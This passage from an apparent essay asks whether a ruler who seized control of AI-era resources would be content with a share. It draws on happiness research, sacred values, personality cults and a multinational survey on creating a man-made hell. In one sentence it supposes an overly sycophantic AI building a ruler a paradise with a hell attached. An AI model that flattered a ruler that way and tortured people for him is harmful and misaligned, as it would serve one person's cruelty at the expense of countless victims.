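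Killingsworth then analysed the data with Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman, who had co-written the 2010 study. They found that happiness did level off among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, but kept rising for everyone else. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 people from the general population with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, and found that the wealthy were substantially happier.

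These findings fit the logarithmic curve better than the saturating one, which is some evidence against the idea that selfish wants run out early. They don't show that money causes all of the happiness, since cheerful people may also earn more. Happiness is also an imperfect measure of what people want, since a ruler might fight for a second galaxy that made him no happier. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth takes the continuing rise as evidence against the worry that people are chasing things that don't make them happy. If he is right, a wise AI adviser couldn't simply tell a greedy ruler that having more would do nothing for him.

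The evidence covers only a tiny part of the range at issue. Going from an income of $50,000 to one of $50 million takes about ten doublings. The Sun alone gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. Going from one person's share of today's energy to 10 billion galaxies would take nearly 150 doublings. Reported happiness could rise logarithmically over the first ten doublings and level off anywhere after that, and it must level off somewhere if people report it on a scale with a top. The studies are a good reason to distrust confident claims about how much is "enough" for a selfish person, but they are very little evidence about whether that point comes before the first galaxy.

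How billionaires use their money is more direct evidence of what they want. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At an assumed return of 5%, they could spend about $800 billion a year without getting poorer, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of that return. They give barely a larger share of their wealth than the middle class does, even though they are thousands of times richer. If their selfish wants had saturated and they cared even slightly about helping others, then by the mixed-motive arithmetic they would be giving away nearly everything.

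Billionaires don't seem to be spending their fortunes on themselves. A $500 million yacht costs a man with $200 billion a quarter of one per cent of his fortune, and he can use only a few yachts. Most of the money stays invested. Some billionaires plan to give it away when they die, and others need to stay invested to keep control of their companies. Some may like having more than their rivals. So consumption probably does saturate, as claimed in the case against the fanatic, but these billionaires apparently still want to accumulate more.

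Billionaires are also an unusual group, because many people who would have been content with ten million dollars stopped working once they had it. The same selection will apply much more strongly to whoever seizes control of the world's resources. Nearly linear wants may be less common among people in general. A rough guess in Forethought's essay implies that about one person in ten would have such wants, whether selfish, ideological or altruistic, by the time people bargained over the universe.

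### Moral concern and large numbers

The best-known evidence on ordinary moral concern suggests the opposite of Premise 2, that the demands of a cause grow with the means to meet them. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told some people that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

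People offered hardly any more to save a hundred times as many birds, which is even flatter than a logarithmic curve. This may be partly because the researchers also told people what share of all such birds the deaths represented, and even the largest share was only about 2%. Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this type in 1997 and found that people offered more to save more in most of them. But people rarely offer in proportion, so someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds almost never offers $8,000 to save 200,000.

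These answers don't show that moral wants stop growing, because the people surveyed would have had to pay with money they needed for other things. A ruler with 9.9 billion spare galaxies could save all the birds without giving up anything he needed. The answers do show that many people who sincerely care about a problem don't think about its size. If that stayed true of a ruler, he might fund one bird sanctuary, feel satisfied and do nothing for the other birds.

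Fanatics could be different. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers the possibility that they neglect scale and think only about the short term, but says the opposite is "arguably just as plausible". This claim is much weaker than premise 2 requires, and the essay supports it mainly with the grand ambitions that fanatical leaders have announced.

Sacred values complicate the matter further. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied them as "protected values" in experiments published in 1997. People who held such a value tended to say that destroying a little of what they held sacred was as wrong as destroying a lot. This is almost the reverse of a linear want, because someone who finds one blasphemer as intolerable as a million gains nothing from getting rid of all but one.

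Such a person could be a very dangerous ruler or a fairly harmless one. If he wants there to be no blasphemy anywhere, his want is all-or-nothing, and he will fight however poor his odds. If he only wants to take no part in it himself, one small corner of the universe is enough. People with protected values often care most about what they do themselves, so the harmless kind may well be common. Katsafanas's fanatics, who feel threatened by other people's unbelief, would be the dangerous kind.

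### Causes that can be finished

Some fanatical aims require few resources. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, on top of it, is the third holiest in Islam. The compound covers about 15 hectares. A ruler who wanted only to control it, and would kill anyone to do so, would have no use for other planets. Given a choice between a guaranteed 1% of the universe and a gamble for all of it, he would take the 1% if it included the site and otherwise gamble at any odds.

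Even ten billion galaxies wouldn't help two rulers who both wanted sole control of the Temple Mount, because there is only one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have both assassinated leaders of their own side who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land. A war over the 15-hectare site could be terrible for everyone nearby, and with advanced weapons, for everyone on Earth. But a fanatic who won it would leave nearly all of the universe's resources to other people. According to the case against the fanatic, only a satisfied egoist would do that.

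It is harder to be sure that a local aim will stay local. In September 1938, Hitler announced that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and less than six months later his troops were in Prague. He was lying, since he had already written about conquering land much further east. ISIS did care about Dabiq, a Syrian town of no military importance, but because it believed a prophecy that a battle there would begin the countdown to the apocalypse. When it lost the town in 2016, it decided that the prophesied battle was still to come.

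Other movements have taken the country they wanted and stopped roughly at its borders. The Vietnamese communists fought for three decades to unite Vietnam. After they succeeded in 1975, they sent hundreds of thousands of people to re-education camps. They invaded Cambodia in 1978, mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking them, and withdrew in 1989. They did not try to conquer the world for communism.

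The Taliban have shown little interest in ruling anywhere but Afghanistan since they retook it in 2021, but their demands on Afghans have kept growing. They barred girls from secondary school, then women from universities, and in 2024 they issued a law against women letting their voices be heard in public. A territorial aim can be finished because everyone can see where the border is, but no clear point marks when a population has become pure enough. A ruler who wants no more territory may therefore never stop demanding more of his people.

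## Glory, rank and legacy as selfish wants without a limit

A selfish ruler with no doctrine can also want things from people that he can't get from more territory. He may want to rank above them, or want them to adore him or remember him forever. These wants are probably the most serious objection to premise 1 of the case against the fanatic, that a selfish person takes few resources to satisfy.

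### Hobbes on glory

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes names three main causes of quarrel: gain, safety and glory, by which he means the pleasure of feeling superior. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he says people can fight for glory over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". He also observes that some people enjoy conquest so much that they pursue it "farther than their security requires".

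A ruler who owned nearly everything and had unbeatable guards would have little reason to fight for gain or safety. This weakens another of Hobbes's remarks as evidence that ambition is endless. In an earlier chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he wrote that everyone has a restless desire for power that ends only in death. But he explained that people often seek more power to protect what they have, rather than for more pleasure, and a ruler nobody could threaten wouldn't need to do that.

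The same passage describes what kings want once they are safe. Some want ease and sensual pleasure, and those wants probably have a limit. Others want fame from new conquests or admiration for their skill at some art. Hobbes explains in *De Cive* why abundance can't supply fame or admiration to everyone. He says glory, like honour, consists in comparison, so if everybody has it, nobody does.

### Positional goods

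The economist Fred Hirsch gave such things their modern name, *positional goods*, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The worth of a positional good to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. Even an economy that grows enough to give everyone a car can't give everyone the best house in town.

Robert Frank, another economist, argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that people who compete for such goods impose large economic costs on one another, as well as hurt feelings. If other families bid up the price of houses near good schools, for instance, a family that doesn't spend more ends up near a worse school. Frank proposes a tax like the charges governments put on pollution, but nobody could impose one on a ruler who owned everything.

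In 1995, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to measure how much people care about relative position. Each of the 12 questions offered a choice between two worlds. In the income question, a person could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, so $100,000 would buy twice as much as $50,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others. Respondents cared most about relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time.

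Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post on the evidence, cites a Swedish study in which people cared a great deal about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure or car safety did. This roughly matches Hobbes's distinction between ease and glory. A ruler who wants praise may need others to have less, which comfort and safety don't require.

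These answers are only hypothetical choices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that they depend on the survey's design, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. The Harvard respondents also split almost evenly, so the survey gives no reason to think that every egoist cares about rank. People who seize power probably care more about rank than public health staff do, but the survey doesn't measure how much more.

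### Three kinds of glory

A ruler who wants to outrank everyone alive can need surprisingly few resources. Suppose he divides 10 billion galaxies among himself and 10 billion other people. To be the richest, he can keep two galaxies and leave everyone else almost one each. To be a million times as rich as anyone else, he has to keep about a million galaxies, or 0.01% of the total. He would take half of the galaxies only if he wanted to be 10 billion times as rich as anyone else.

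A ruler who wants the highest rank has what he wants once nobody is above him, but he then has to keep it that way. He might forbid other people to grow richer, cleverer or more popular than he is. He can also get further ahead by making them worse off, and he loses nothing by this if he has no use for what he destroys. The danger to other people therefore comes less from how much he consumes than from his reasons to hold them down. If two rulers both insist on being first, no division of the galaxies will satisfy them both.

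The desire to be more famous than other rulers is harder to satisfy. A ruler who wanted only to conquer more land than Alexander the Great did could stop after his first large planet, because a dead rival's record can't grow. But a living rival can always build a bigger monument. A ruler who wants to remain the greatest of all time also has to worry that someone later will surpass him, and he can rule that out only by controlling what later people do. His desire could then become all-or-nothing, like that of a fanatic who can't tolerate a single heretic. Hobbes thought that men compete with the living rather than the dead, and praise the dead too highly to belittle their living rivals. If he was right, a ruler without living rivals might lose interest in dead ones like Alexander.

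A ruler can keep adding admirers as long as he has the resources to make them. If each new admirer pleases him as much as the last and needs the same amount of energy, his want is linear. For example, if one star can support ten billion admirers and a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, one galaxy can hold a thousand billion billion admirers, and a second galaxy doubles the number. Once his comfort was provided for, he could use nearly the whole universe to satisfy even a slight want of this kind, just as a mostly selfish ruler could for a small cause.

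It is doubtful that anyone's vanity works like that. Like the people asked about drowning birds, a ruler may be unable to feel the difference between a trillion admirers and a quadrillion. A full stadium might please him just as much. But someone who collects admirers the way others collect money could keep going because he likes to see the number rise.

### Niyazov's golden statue

Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan from 1985 until his death in December 2006, at first as a Soviet party secretary. He renamed the months and the days of the week, and made his book, the *Ruhnama*, required reading in schools and part of the driving test. His gold-plated statue on a tall arch in the capital, Ashgabat, turned to face the sun, the Associated Press reported when workers removed it.

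Rechel and McKee (2007), in *The effects of dictatorship on health*, describe cuts to public services in the same years. In January 2004 Niyazov signed a decree to dismiss 15,000 health workers, about a third of the medical workforce, and replace them with untrained conscripts. Just afterwards he announced a new $12 million health ministry building in the shape of the snake that symbolises medicine. In February 2005 he ordered every hospital outside Ashgabat to close. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that he closed the regional hospitals, but Rechel and McKee say officials never fully carried out the order because of international protests.

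A year later Niyazov cancelled the pensions of 100,000 old people and cut many of the rest, which had been between $10 and $90 a month, according to the Taipei Times (2006). At the lowest rate, 100,000 pensions would cost $12 million a year, the price of the snake-shaped building. But he reportedly controlled a $3 billion fund at a German bank, enough to pay those pensions for 250 years, so he could have pursued glory and still paid them.

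Turkmenistan had some of the world's largest gas reserves, and poverty there under Niyazov had more to do with neglect and corruption than with the cost of his personality cult. His rule is evidence against the idea that a selfish ruler will share what he doesn't need. He had more than he could spend on himself, and he still took pensions from old people.

Wanting to look successful may also have done harm. Rechel and McKee cite reports, some from opposition websites, that health officials secretly banned doctors from recording diseases such as measles and cholera, and that doctors had to record plague deaths as food poisoning. A government that wants the world to admire its golden age has a reason to hide an epidemic, and doing so takes almost no resources.

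Niyazov's statue outlasted him by less than four years. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdymuhammedov, had the arch dismantled in August 2010. IWPR's *Gold Statue of Late Turkmen Leader Comes Down* gives the arch's height as 63 metres. Its replacement was a 95-metre monument, and IWPR's *Turkmen Authorities Continue White Elephant Projects* puts the cost at $218 million. Berdymuhammedov later got a gilded statue of his own, which parliament ordered unanimously, The Moscow Times reported. This looks like competition with a dead rival, though Hobbes held that men compete only with the living. A new ruler also has practical reasons to remove reminders of the old one.

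### Ceaușescu's palace

Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania from 1965 to 1989. After visiting China and North Korea in 1971, he built a personality cult like theirs at home, and the press called him the Genius of the Carpathians. When he became president in 1974, he carried a sceptre. The painter Salvador Dalí sent a telegram mockingly congratulating him on the sceptre, and the party newspaper printed the message, apparently taking it as sincere.

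In the 1980s Ceaușescu had much of old Bucharest demolished to make room for a huge palace and a boulevard leading to it. About 40,000 people lost their homes. Elsewhere, Romanians queued for rationed food and sat in barely heated flats. The palace added to these shortages, but a larger cause was Ceaușescu's decision to repay around $10 billion of foreign debt quickly by exporting food and fuel. He wanted to be free of foreign creditors, which suited his nationalism, his communism and probably his pride.

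On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a mass rally in Bucharest that his officials organised to show support for him. Part of the crowd began to jeer. Live television showed him stopping in confusion, and he fled the next day. A firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day. After almost twenty years of staged applause, he seems to have had little idea what people thought of him.

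### Vanity or a test of loyalty

Even a ruler who cared nothing for praise might find such a cult useful. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (2012) points out that a dictator can't use threats or bribes to find out whether people really worship him. The political scientist Xavier Márquez argues in *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* (2015) that repression makes this problem worse because it gives everyone a reason to lie.

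In *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020) treat extravagant praise as a way for a dictator to sort subordinates. Repeating an absurd lie is unpleasant, but less so for people who are loyal and half believe it, or who have few scruples about anything. The dictator can use both groups, and might put the believers in charge of propaganda and the unscrupulous in the secret police.

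Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose an official gets a reward worth 5 for calling the ruler the greatest scientist alive. On the same scale, the embarrassment of saying so is 1 for a believer, 3 for an opportunist and 8 for an honest sceptic. The first two say it and the sceptic doesn't, so the ruler knows whom to exclude. But once other officials have repeated the phrase for years, the sceptic's embarrassment may fall to 4, and he will say it too. The ruler then needs more embarrassing praise to identify sceptics. Flattery can therefore keep growing even if the ruler doesn't enjoy it.

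Márquez (2020), in *Unscrupulous Flattery*, likes the model but doubts it explains the most famous cults. Stalin didn't need flattery to learn that his colleagues were ruthless, since he had watched them at work. Márquez thinks the cult did more to stop them from uniting against him. The model also doesn't explain Niyazov's statues well, because testing a few officials doesn't require millions of dollars' worth of monuments.

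The size of a ruler's cult is poor evidence of how much glory the ruler wanted, because other people can also enlarge it for their own ends. Soviet institutions competed to name themselves after party leaders, hoping for money or protection. One university wanted to take the name of Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest allies, partly to get funding for a new dormitory. When a local committee planned a bust of Lenin, the committee above it had to have a bigger one.

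A dictator can want flattery both as a test of loyalty and out of vanity, but the two motives conflict in one way. In the model of Crabtree and colleagues, he values flattery only as information about his subordinates. If he also enjoys it, he will find it harder to judge them, and he may come to believe his own propaganda. Ceaușescu's honours from abroad are some evidence of vanity, since the honorary knighthood Britain gave him in 1978 wasn't a test of anyone's loyalty in Bucharest, though it was useful propaganda at home.

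The explanations lead to different predictions about a ruler with a fully loyal machine army. If he held parades only to test his officials, the cult would end, because he would no longer need officials. If he enjoyed the parades, abundance would let him expand the cult, even to a parade every day on every planet. The historical record doesn't show which motive is more common.

### Simulated crowds and staged victories

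One objection is that faking glory may take few resources. A computer could give a ruler a simulated galaxy to conquer and a trillion simulated subjects to cheer him, leaving the real galaxies for other people to use.

Emperors have sometimes been satisfied with ceremonial honors. In AD 67 Nero drove a ten-horse chariot at the Olympic Games, fell out and didn't finish the race, but the judges still gave him the victor's crown. He rewarded the judges with money and freed Greece from taxes, so indulging his vanity benefited the Greeks more than beating him would have.

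Many people say they wouldn't settle for a simulation. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any life you liked while you floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel that we have. But some of this reluctance may be a dislike of change. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in a 2010 study to imagine that their lives had been simulated, nearly half wanted to stay in the machine. A ruler who grew used to simulated triumphs might not miss real ones.

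A better reason for doubt comes from Hobbes, who observed that we despise the praise of people we despise. A ruler who knows that his admirers are puppets may get little from their applause, and power can't easily win him real admirers. *Authoritarian rallying as reputational cascade* examined the jump in support for Vladimir Putin after Russia annexed Crimea. It used a survey method that lets people reveal an opinion without stating it openly, and found that three quarters of those who rallied to Putin were hiding their real views to some degree.

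Advanced technology might let a ruler build conscious minds that sincerely adore him, though he would know that he had designed them to do so. If that doesn't bother him, he values resources linearly, because he could use every star to make more admirers. If it does, he needs admirers who could have thought badly of him, which gives him some reason to leave people free and give them something to admire. He might also want real rivals to beat, which is fine in a game such as chess but much worse in a war.

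### What would content him

A ruler who wants unlimited admirers, or fame that nobody can ever surpass, wants resources as much as a fanatic does. He would accept similar odds in a gamble for the whole universe, and premise 1 is false for him. A ruler who wants only to outrank living people could be satisfied with a small share of resources, as long as others accept a smaller one.

A ruler who wants glory differs from a fanatic, though, in what he would accept from other people. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that removing fanaticism from history might have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan, who mostly let his subjects keep their religions. A co-author replied that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and should be more open to trade. This seems right about a conqueror who wants an empire, but less clearly right about one who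 enjoys humiliating people, since their low position is part of what he wants.

A ruler who wants admirers can often share resources with people who want to live well. If his subjects gave him an hour of ceremony a week, about 0.6% of their time, they could otherwise live almost any way they liked. A fanatic with a long list of forbidden practices would reject most of those lives. But sharing only works if the ruler wants admirers with full lives of their own. If he cares only about their number, he will make minds that need as few resources as possible to adore him, which may leave nothing for anyone else.

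A selfish ruler might also come to care what people privately think. A subject who bows in public and mocks him at home would satisfy him if he wanted only obedience and applause, but not if he needed sincere admiration. That need would give him a reason to search people's minds for contempt, much as the fanatic searches them for heresy.

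## Punishment and cruelty as aims

If a ruler wants other people to suffer, the share of the universe he would use is a poor guide to how dangerous he is, because suffering takes very few resources to produce. He could leave nearly every galaxy to others and still do more harm than all the tyrants in history combined.

### How little cruelty costs

The harm a ruler does through punishment equals the resources he gives to it multiplied by the suffering each unit produces. In the past, torturers needed guards and buildings, and they had to stop when their victims died. In the future, machines could guard the victims and advanced medicine could keep them alive.

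Suppose again that one star can support ten billion people. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived. If every one of them had spent fifty years in agony, which is far worse than what happened, the total would be about six trillion years of agony. Ten billion prisoners around a single star would exceed that total in less than 600 years, and the Sun has about five billion years left. A ruler with 10 billion galaxies would be using one star in a thousand billion billion.

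Even if a ruler's desire for cruelty saturates, he may still fill a star's prisons. Suppose the first thousand prisoners give him half of all the satisfaction he could ever get from cruelty, and a million give him 99.9% of it. Filling the rest of the prisons would add only about 0.1%, but if the star's energy would otherwise go unused, he has no reason to forgo even that. He might readily give up those extra prisoners in exchange for something else, but someone would have to make the offer.

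Someone who wants suffering will get more of it from the same resources than someone who tolerates it. For example, a ruler who used 0.01% of his galaxies for torture would cause as much suffering as one who used 1% for servants whose lives were a hundredth as bad as torture.

### Deterrence and desert

Many cruel punishments have a purpose beyond the suffering they cause. Bentham thought that all punishment was an evil in itself, justified only if it prevented a greater evil. A ruler who agreed with him would punish people to frighten others, and convincing false reports of punishment would serve him just as well. He might sometimes have to carry out a threat so that people believed the next one, but once nobody was able to disobey him, he would have no reason to keep punishing people.

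Retributivism is the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. In Kant's classic example, the people of an island decide to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, but they must first execute the last murderer in their prison. The execution could deter nobody, since there would be no society left to protect. A retributivist ruler would likewise gain nothing from rumours of prisoners' screams, and he might be content with a prison that nobody outside had heard of.

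Most people seem to be retributivists to some degree. In a 2006 study, the psychologist Kevin Carlsmith asked people to set a criminal's punishment and let them choose which facts to learn about the case. They were more interested in how serious the crime was than in whether the sentence would deter anyone.

It is much harder to tell what motivated the people who ran history's torture prisons. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that the suffering in Nazi camps, the Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng often seemed to exceed what deterrence, interrogation and social control required, and suggests that retribution was also at work. That is plausible, but brutal guards and pressure for confessions could produce the same excess. An interrogator at Tuol Sleng wrote in a notebook, quoted in the historian David Chandler's *Voices from S-21* (1999),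 that the purpose of torture was to get answers and that it was not done for fun. Nearly all the prisoners there were then killed, which someone who wanted their pain to last would not have done.

### Two limits, and how a doctrine can remove them

Ordinary retributivism limits who is punished and how much they suffer. Althaus and co-authors note that most people want to punish a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want anyone to suffer extremely or permanently. Kant insisted on both limits. He held that only the guilty may be punished, that the penalty must match the crime, and that even a murderer must be executed without degrading mistreatment.

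A doctrine that treats ordinary people as criminals can remove any limit on who is punished. In a 1937 toast, Stalin promised to destroy anyone whose actions or even thoughts threatened the unity of the socialist state, along with their kin. Some religious texts condemn most of humanity. In two sayings in *Sahih al-Bukhari*, one of the most authoritative collections in Sunni Islam, people bound for hell outnumber those bound for paradise by about 100 to 1 in one and 1,000 to 1 in the other.

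People who believe that punishment should fit the crime can still endorse punishment without end. The eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards argued that because God is infinitely worthy of obedience, a sin against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. A secular fanatic can reach a similar conclusion by deciding that his enemies can never reform or atone, and so should never be released.

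Doctrines can also limit punishment. In the hells of Buddhism and Hinduism, sinners suffer only until they have exhausted their bad karma. Some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, and others believe that the damned cease to exist. Many secular fanatics have wanted to exterminate their enemies rather than torment them, and a universe they controlled might contain very little life. Suffering would continue on a vast scale only if a ruler's doctrine condemned a great many people and required that they be kept alive.

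### A survey about creating hell

To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept the answers of 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a valid age and didn't badly contradict themselves about what people deserve. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale.

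- If there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever."
- If they could, they would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever."
- The world should have such a system.

Two further questions checked whether people meant their earlier answers. One asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "not at all" through minutes and hours to millions of years and finally "forever". The other asked what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with one of the three statements (5 or higher on the scale), chose "forever" and put the proportion at 1% or more.

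| Statement agreed with, on the joint criterion | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have the system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

More than half of the respondents kept in the sample thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7% does. Seven per cent of the world's population is almost 600 million people. Under the earlier assumption, a ruler could imprison them all with about 6% of one star.

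### How far to trust the answers

The respondents were answering an odd hypothetical question online, often for money, and did not have to give anything up or watch anyone suffer. Althaus and co-authors suspect that some read quickly and used the question to express disapproval of evil people. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent, in which case their reasons for supporting it were not retributive.

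Many answers were also inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% of the respondents who passed the checks agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and only 10.5%, about a fifth of those who agreed, met all three conditions. The Pakistani sample was also the least reliable, because only 13% of the people surveyed there passed the checks, and they are unlikely to be typical Pakistanis. In the American sample, 39% of those recruited through one survey company were atheists or agnostics, far more than in representative surveys.

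Careless clicking can explain only part of the result. Someone who answered at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing that we should create hell and a 1 in 11 chance of picking "forever", and would almost always put the proportion at 1% or more. The combined chance is about 4%, well below the rates in every country. The researchers also excluded anyone whose answers for the percentage of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the percentage who deserve endless agony added up to more than 110%, which removed people who dragged every slider to the far end. Results in a stricter sample of 748 people were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

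The differences between countries are less reliable. In the comments on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), a reader suggested that people who believe in deserved eternal punishment are more prominent in the West than in China. Althaus replied that in the survey, mostly non-religious China had a higher rate than the United States. Another reader noted that the Chinese participants seemed to have answered less carefully, so even the filtered Chinese data might contain more noise. This is a fair objection to ranking the countries, but the American and British answers were more consistent, and even their rates are troubling. The danger requires only one such ruler, and if just one in ten of the Americans and Britons who met the criterion really meant it, that would still be about 1% of the people surveyed there.

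### Leaving judgment to God

Most people who believe in hell would be horrified by a plan to build one. In Christianity and Islam, hell and the judgment of who goes there belong to God, so a ruler who took on that role would be committing blasphemy. A believer who agrees that we should create hell if it didn't exist may have no plan to do so, because he is sure it exists.

Althaus and co-authors accept most of this. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed a man-made hell, and they expect the danger to come from people who misunderstand their religion or twist it to excuse their own sadism. Believers have often tried to fulfill prophecies themselves. Some Christian Zionists, for example, support Israel's territorial expansion to hasten the end times. A ruler might similarly see building heaven and hell as an act of faith because it would make scripture true. Thomas Aquinas wrote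 that the blessed are allowed to see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, so that their own happiness may delight them more. An overly sycophantic AI might build such a ruler a paradise and add a hell because he expected to see one from there.

These routes are speculative, but people may already have tried to control what happens to others after death. In 2023 the news site IranWire reported a former official's claim that men in Iranian prisons had raped virgin prisoners to prevent them from going to paradise. Orthodox Islam gives no one that power. If the claim is true, the men either believed they could decide where someone's soul went or used the belief as an excuse, and their victims suffered just as much either way.

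The objection also doesn't apply to people who don't believe in a God they could leave the matter to. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in endless agony. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it, partly because his work has persuaded him that biology explains why people do what they do. Someone who had the same fantasy but didn't share that belief would have less reason not to act on it.

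### Whether fanatics are the special danger

In the survey, agreement that we should create hell was related to sadism almost as strongly as to some measures of fanaticism. If fanatics were the main source of this danger, the relation to sadism should be much weaker. The correlation with sadism was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), while the correlations with several statements meant to measure fanaticism were between 0.26 and 0.37. The strongest was with the view that society should always uphold one's own core principles, whether or not other people agree.

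Both links are modest. If answers were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that someone in the more sadistic half of the sample had about a 58% chance of being in the half more favourable to hell. For the fanaticism statement with the strongest link, the chance would be about 62%. Neither trait would help much in identifying someone who would really do it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the fanaticism measure because each fanaticism figure comes from a single statement, while the researchers measured sadism with an eight-question scale. They chose that scale because none of its questions mentions people deserving to suffer. Single statements are noisier, and noise weakens correlations, so fanaticism's lead over sadism might have been clearer with a full scale.

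The wish to punish forever can't belong only to fanatics. Althaus and co-authors estimate very roughly that 6–12% of the world's people are ideological fanatics, and in three of their six countries the share of people who would create hell was about twice that. They suggest in a note that anyone who wants eternal torture is arguably a fanatic by definition, but that would make the link between fanaticism and cruelty true by definition too. If people who seize power tend to be high in dark traits, as Davidson expects, a usurper may be more likely to be a sadist than a fanatic. So the claim that fanatics are especially dangerous has to depend on how they would act on the wish for others to suffer, compared with other people who have it.

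### The sadist, the avenger and the righteous punisher

Three simplified types of ruler want people to suffer for different reasons. The selfish sadist enjoys other people's pain, the vengeful egoist wants to hurt those who have wronged him, and the righteous punisher thinks the wicked deserve to suffer.

| | Selfish sadist | Vengeful egoist | Righteous punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Anyone, guilty or not, but perhaps only as many as he can enjoy | His enemies, and perhaps their families | Everyone his doctrine condemns |
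| Duration | Until he gets bored | Until he feels even | Until the debt is paid, which may be never |
| Readiness to stop | Fairly high if something else amuses him more | Uncertain, because revenge may not satisfy him | Low, because stopping would be unjust |
| Willingness to trade | Probably high | Moderate, unless his honour is at stake | Low, because the offer looks like a bribe |

Saddam Hussein's son Uday came close to being a sadist whom nobody could stop. As head of Iraq's Olympic committee, he reportedly had footballers beaten and jailed for losing matches. He ruined many lives, but his victims were mostly people who had come to his attention, and the Iraqi state killed far more people for political reasons. A sadist who is content just to know that his victims are suffering isn't limited to the number he can watch. Obedience won't protect anyone from him, since he doesn't care who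 is guilty.

In a 2013 study by Erin Buckels and colleagues, people who scored high in sadism were the ones willing to work at a dull task for the chance to blast an innocent stranger with noise. This is some evidence that sadists will put up with something unpleasant in order to be cruel, which fits the idea that they could be persuaded to give up cruelty in exchange for something else. But a laboratory experiment with a dull task is little guide to how much a ruler would demand in return.

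The Roman general Sulla was an avenger. After he won a civil war in 82 BC, he posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and he barred their sons and grandsons from public office. He also set a date after which no more names could be added, and within a few years he gave up the dictatorship and retired. A list of enemies can end like this because, unlike sinners, new ones aren't always being born. Sulla also had financial and political motives, and some of his supporters had names added so that they could take the victims' property.

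In experiments that Carlsmith published with Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert in 2008, people who punished a cheat in a game expected to feel better for it. They felt worse than people who had no chance to punish him, apparently because they kept thinking about him. A ruler who reacted this way might decide that revenge wasn't worth the trouble, or he might decide that he hadn't yet taken enough and continue.

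The righteous punisher is the worst of the three only if his doctrine neither spares the innocent nor keeps the punishment from being worse than the crime. A strict follower of Kant would refuse a bribe to release a murderer, but he would observe both limits, so most people would be safer under him than under a sadist. A ruler who thought that 1% of humanity deserved endless agony would be far worse than either, since he would torment tens of millions of people with a clear conscience and have no reason to stop.

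The same person can also be both a sadist and an ideologue. A sadist with no creed has to live with knowing that he hurts people for pleasure, but if he adopts a creed that condemns most of humanity, he can have as many victims as he wants and still think of himself as good. He may then refuse offers he would once have accepted, because accepting them would mean admitting that pleasure had always been his only motive.

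## Ideology and greed in mass killing since 1800

No ruler has ever controlled the resources of a star, so claims about how one would use them are mostly guesswork. But many rulers have killed people with the means they had, and their reasons are some evidence of what others might do with more. Althaus and co-authors collected estimates for episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. They found 116 such episodes, with 266 million deaths in total.

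The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. Althaus and co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. These include the killings under Stalin and Mao, the Second World War (which they split into three entries) and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah led a holy war against "demons" in nineteenth-century China. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed.

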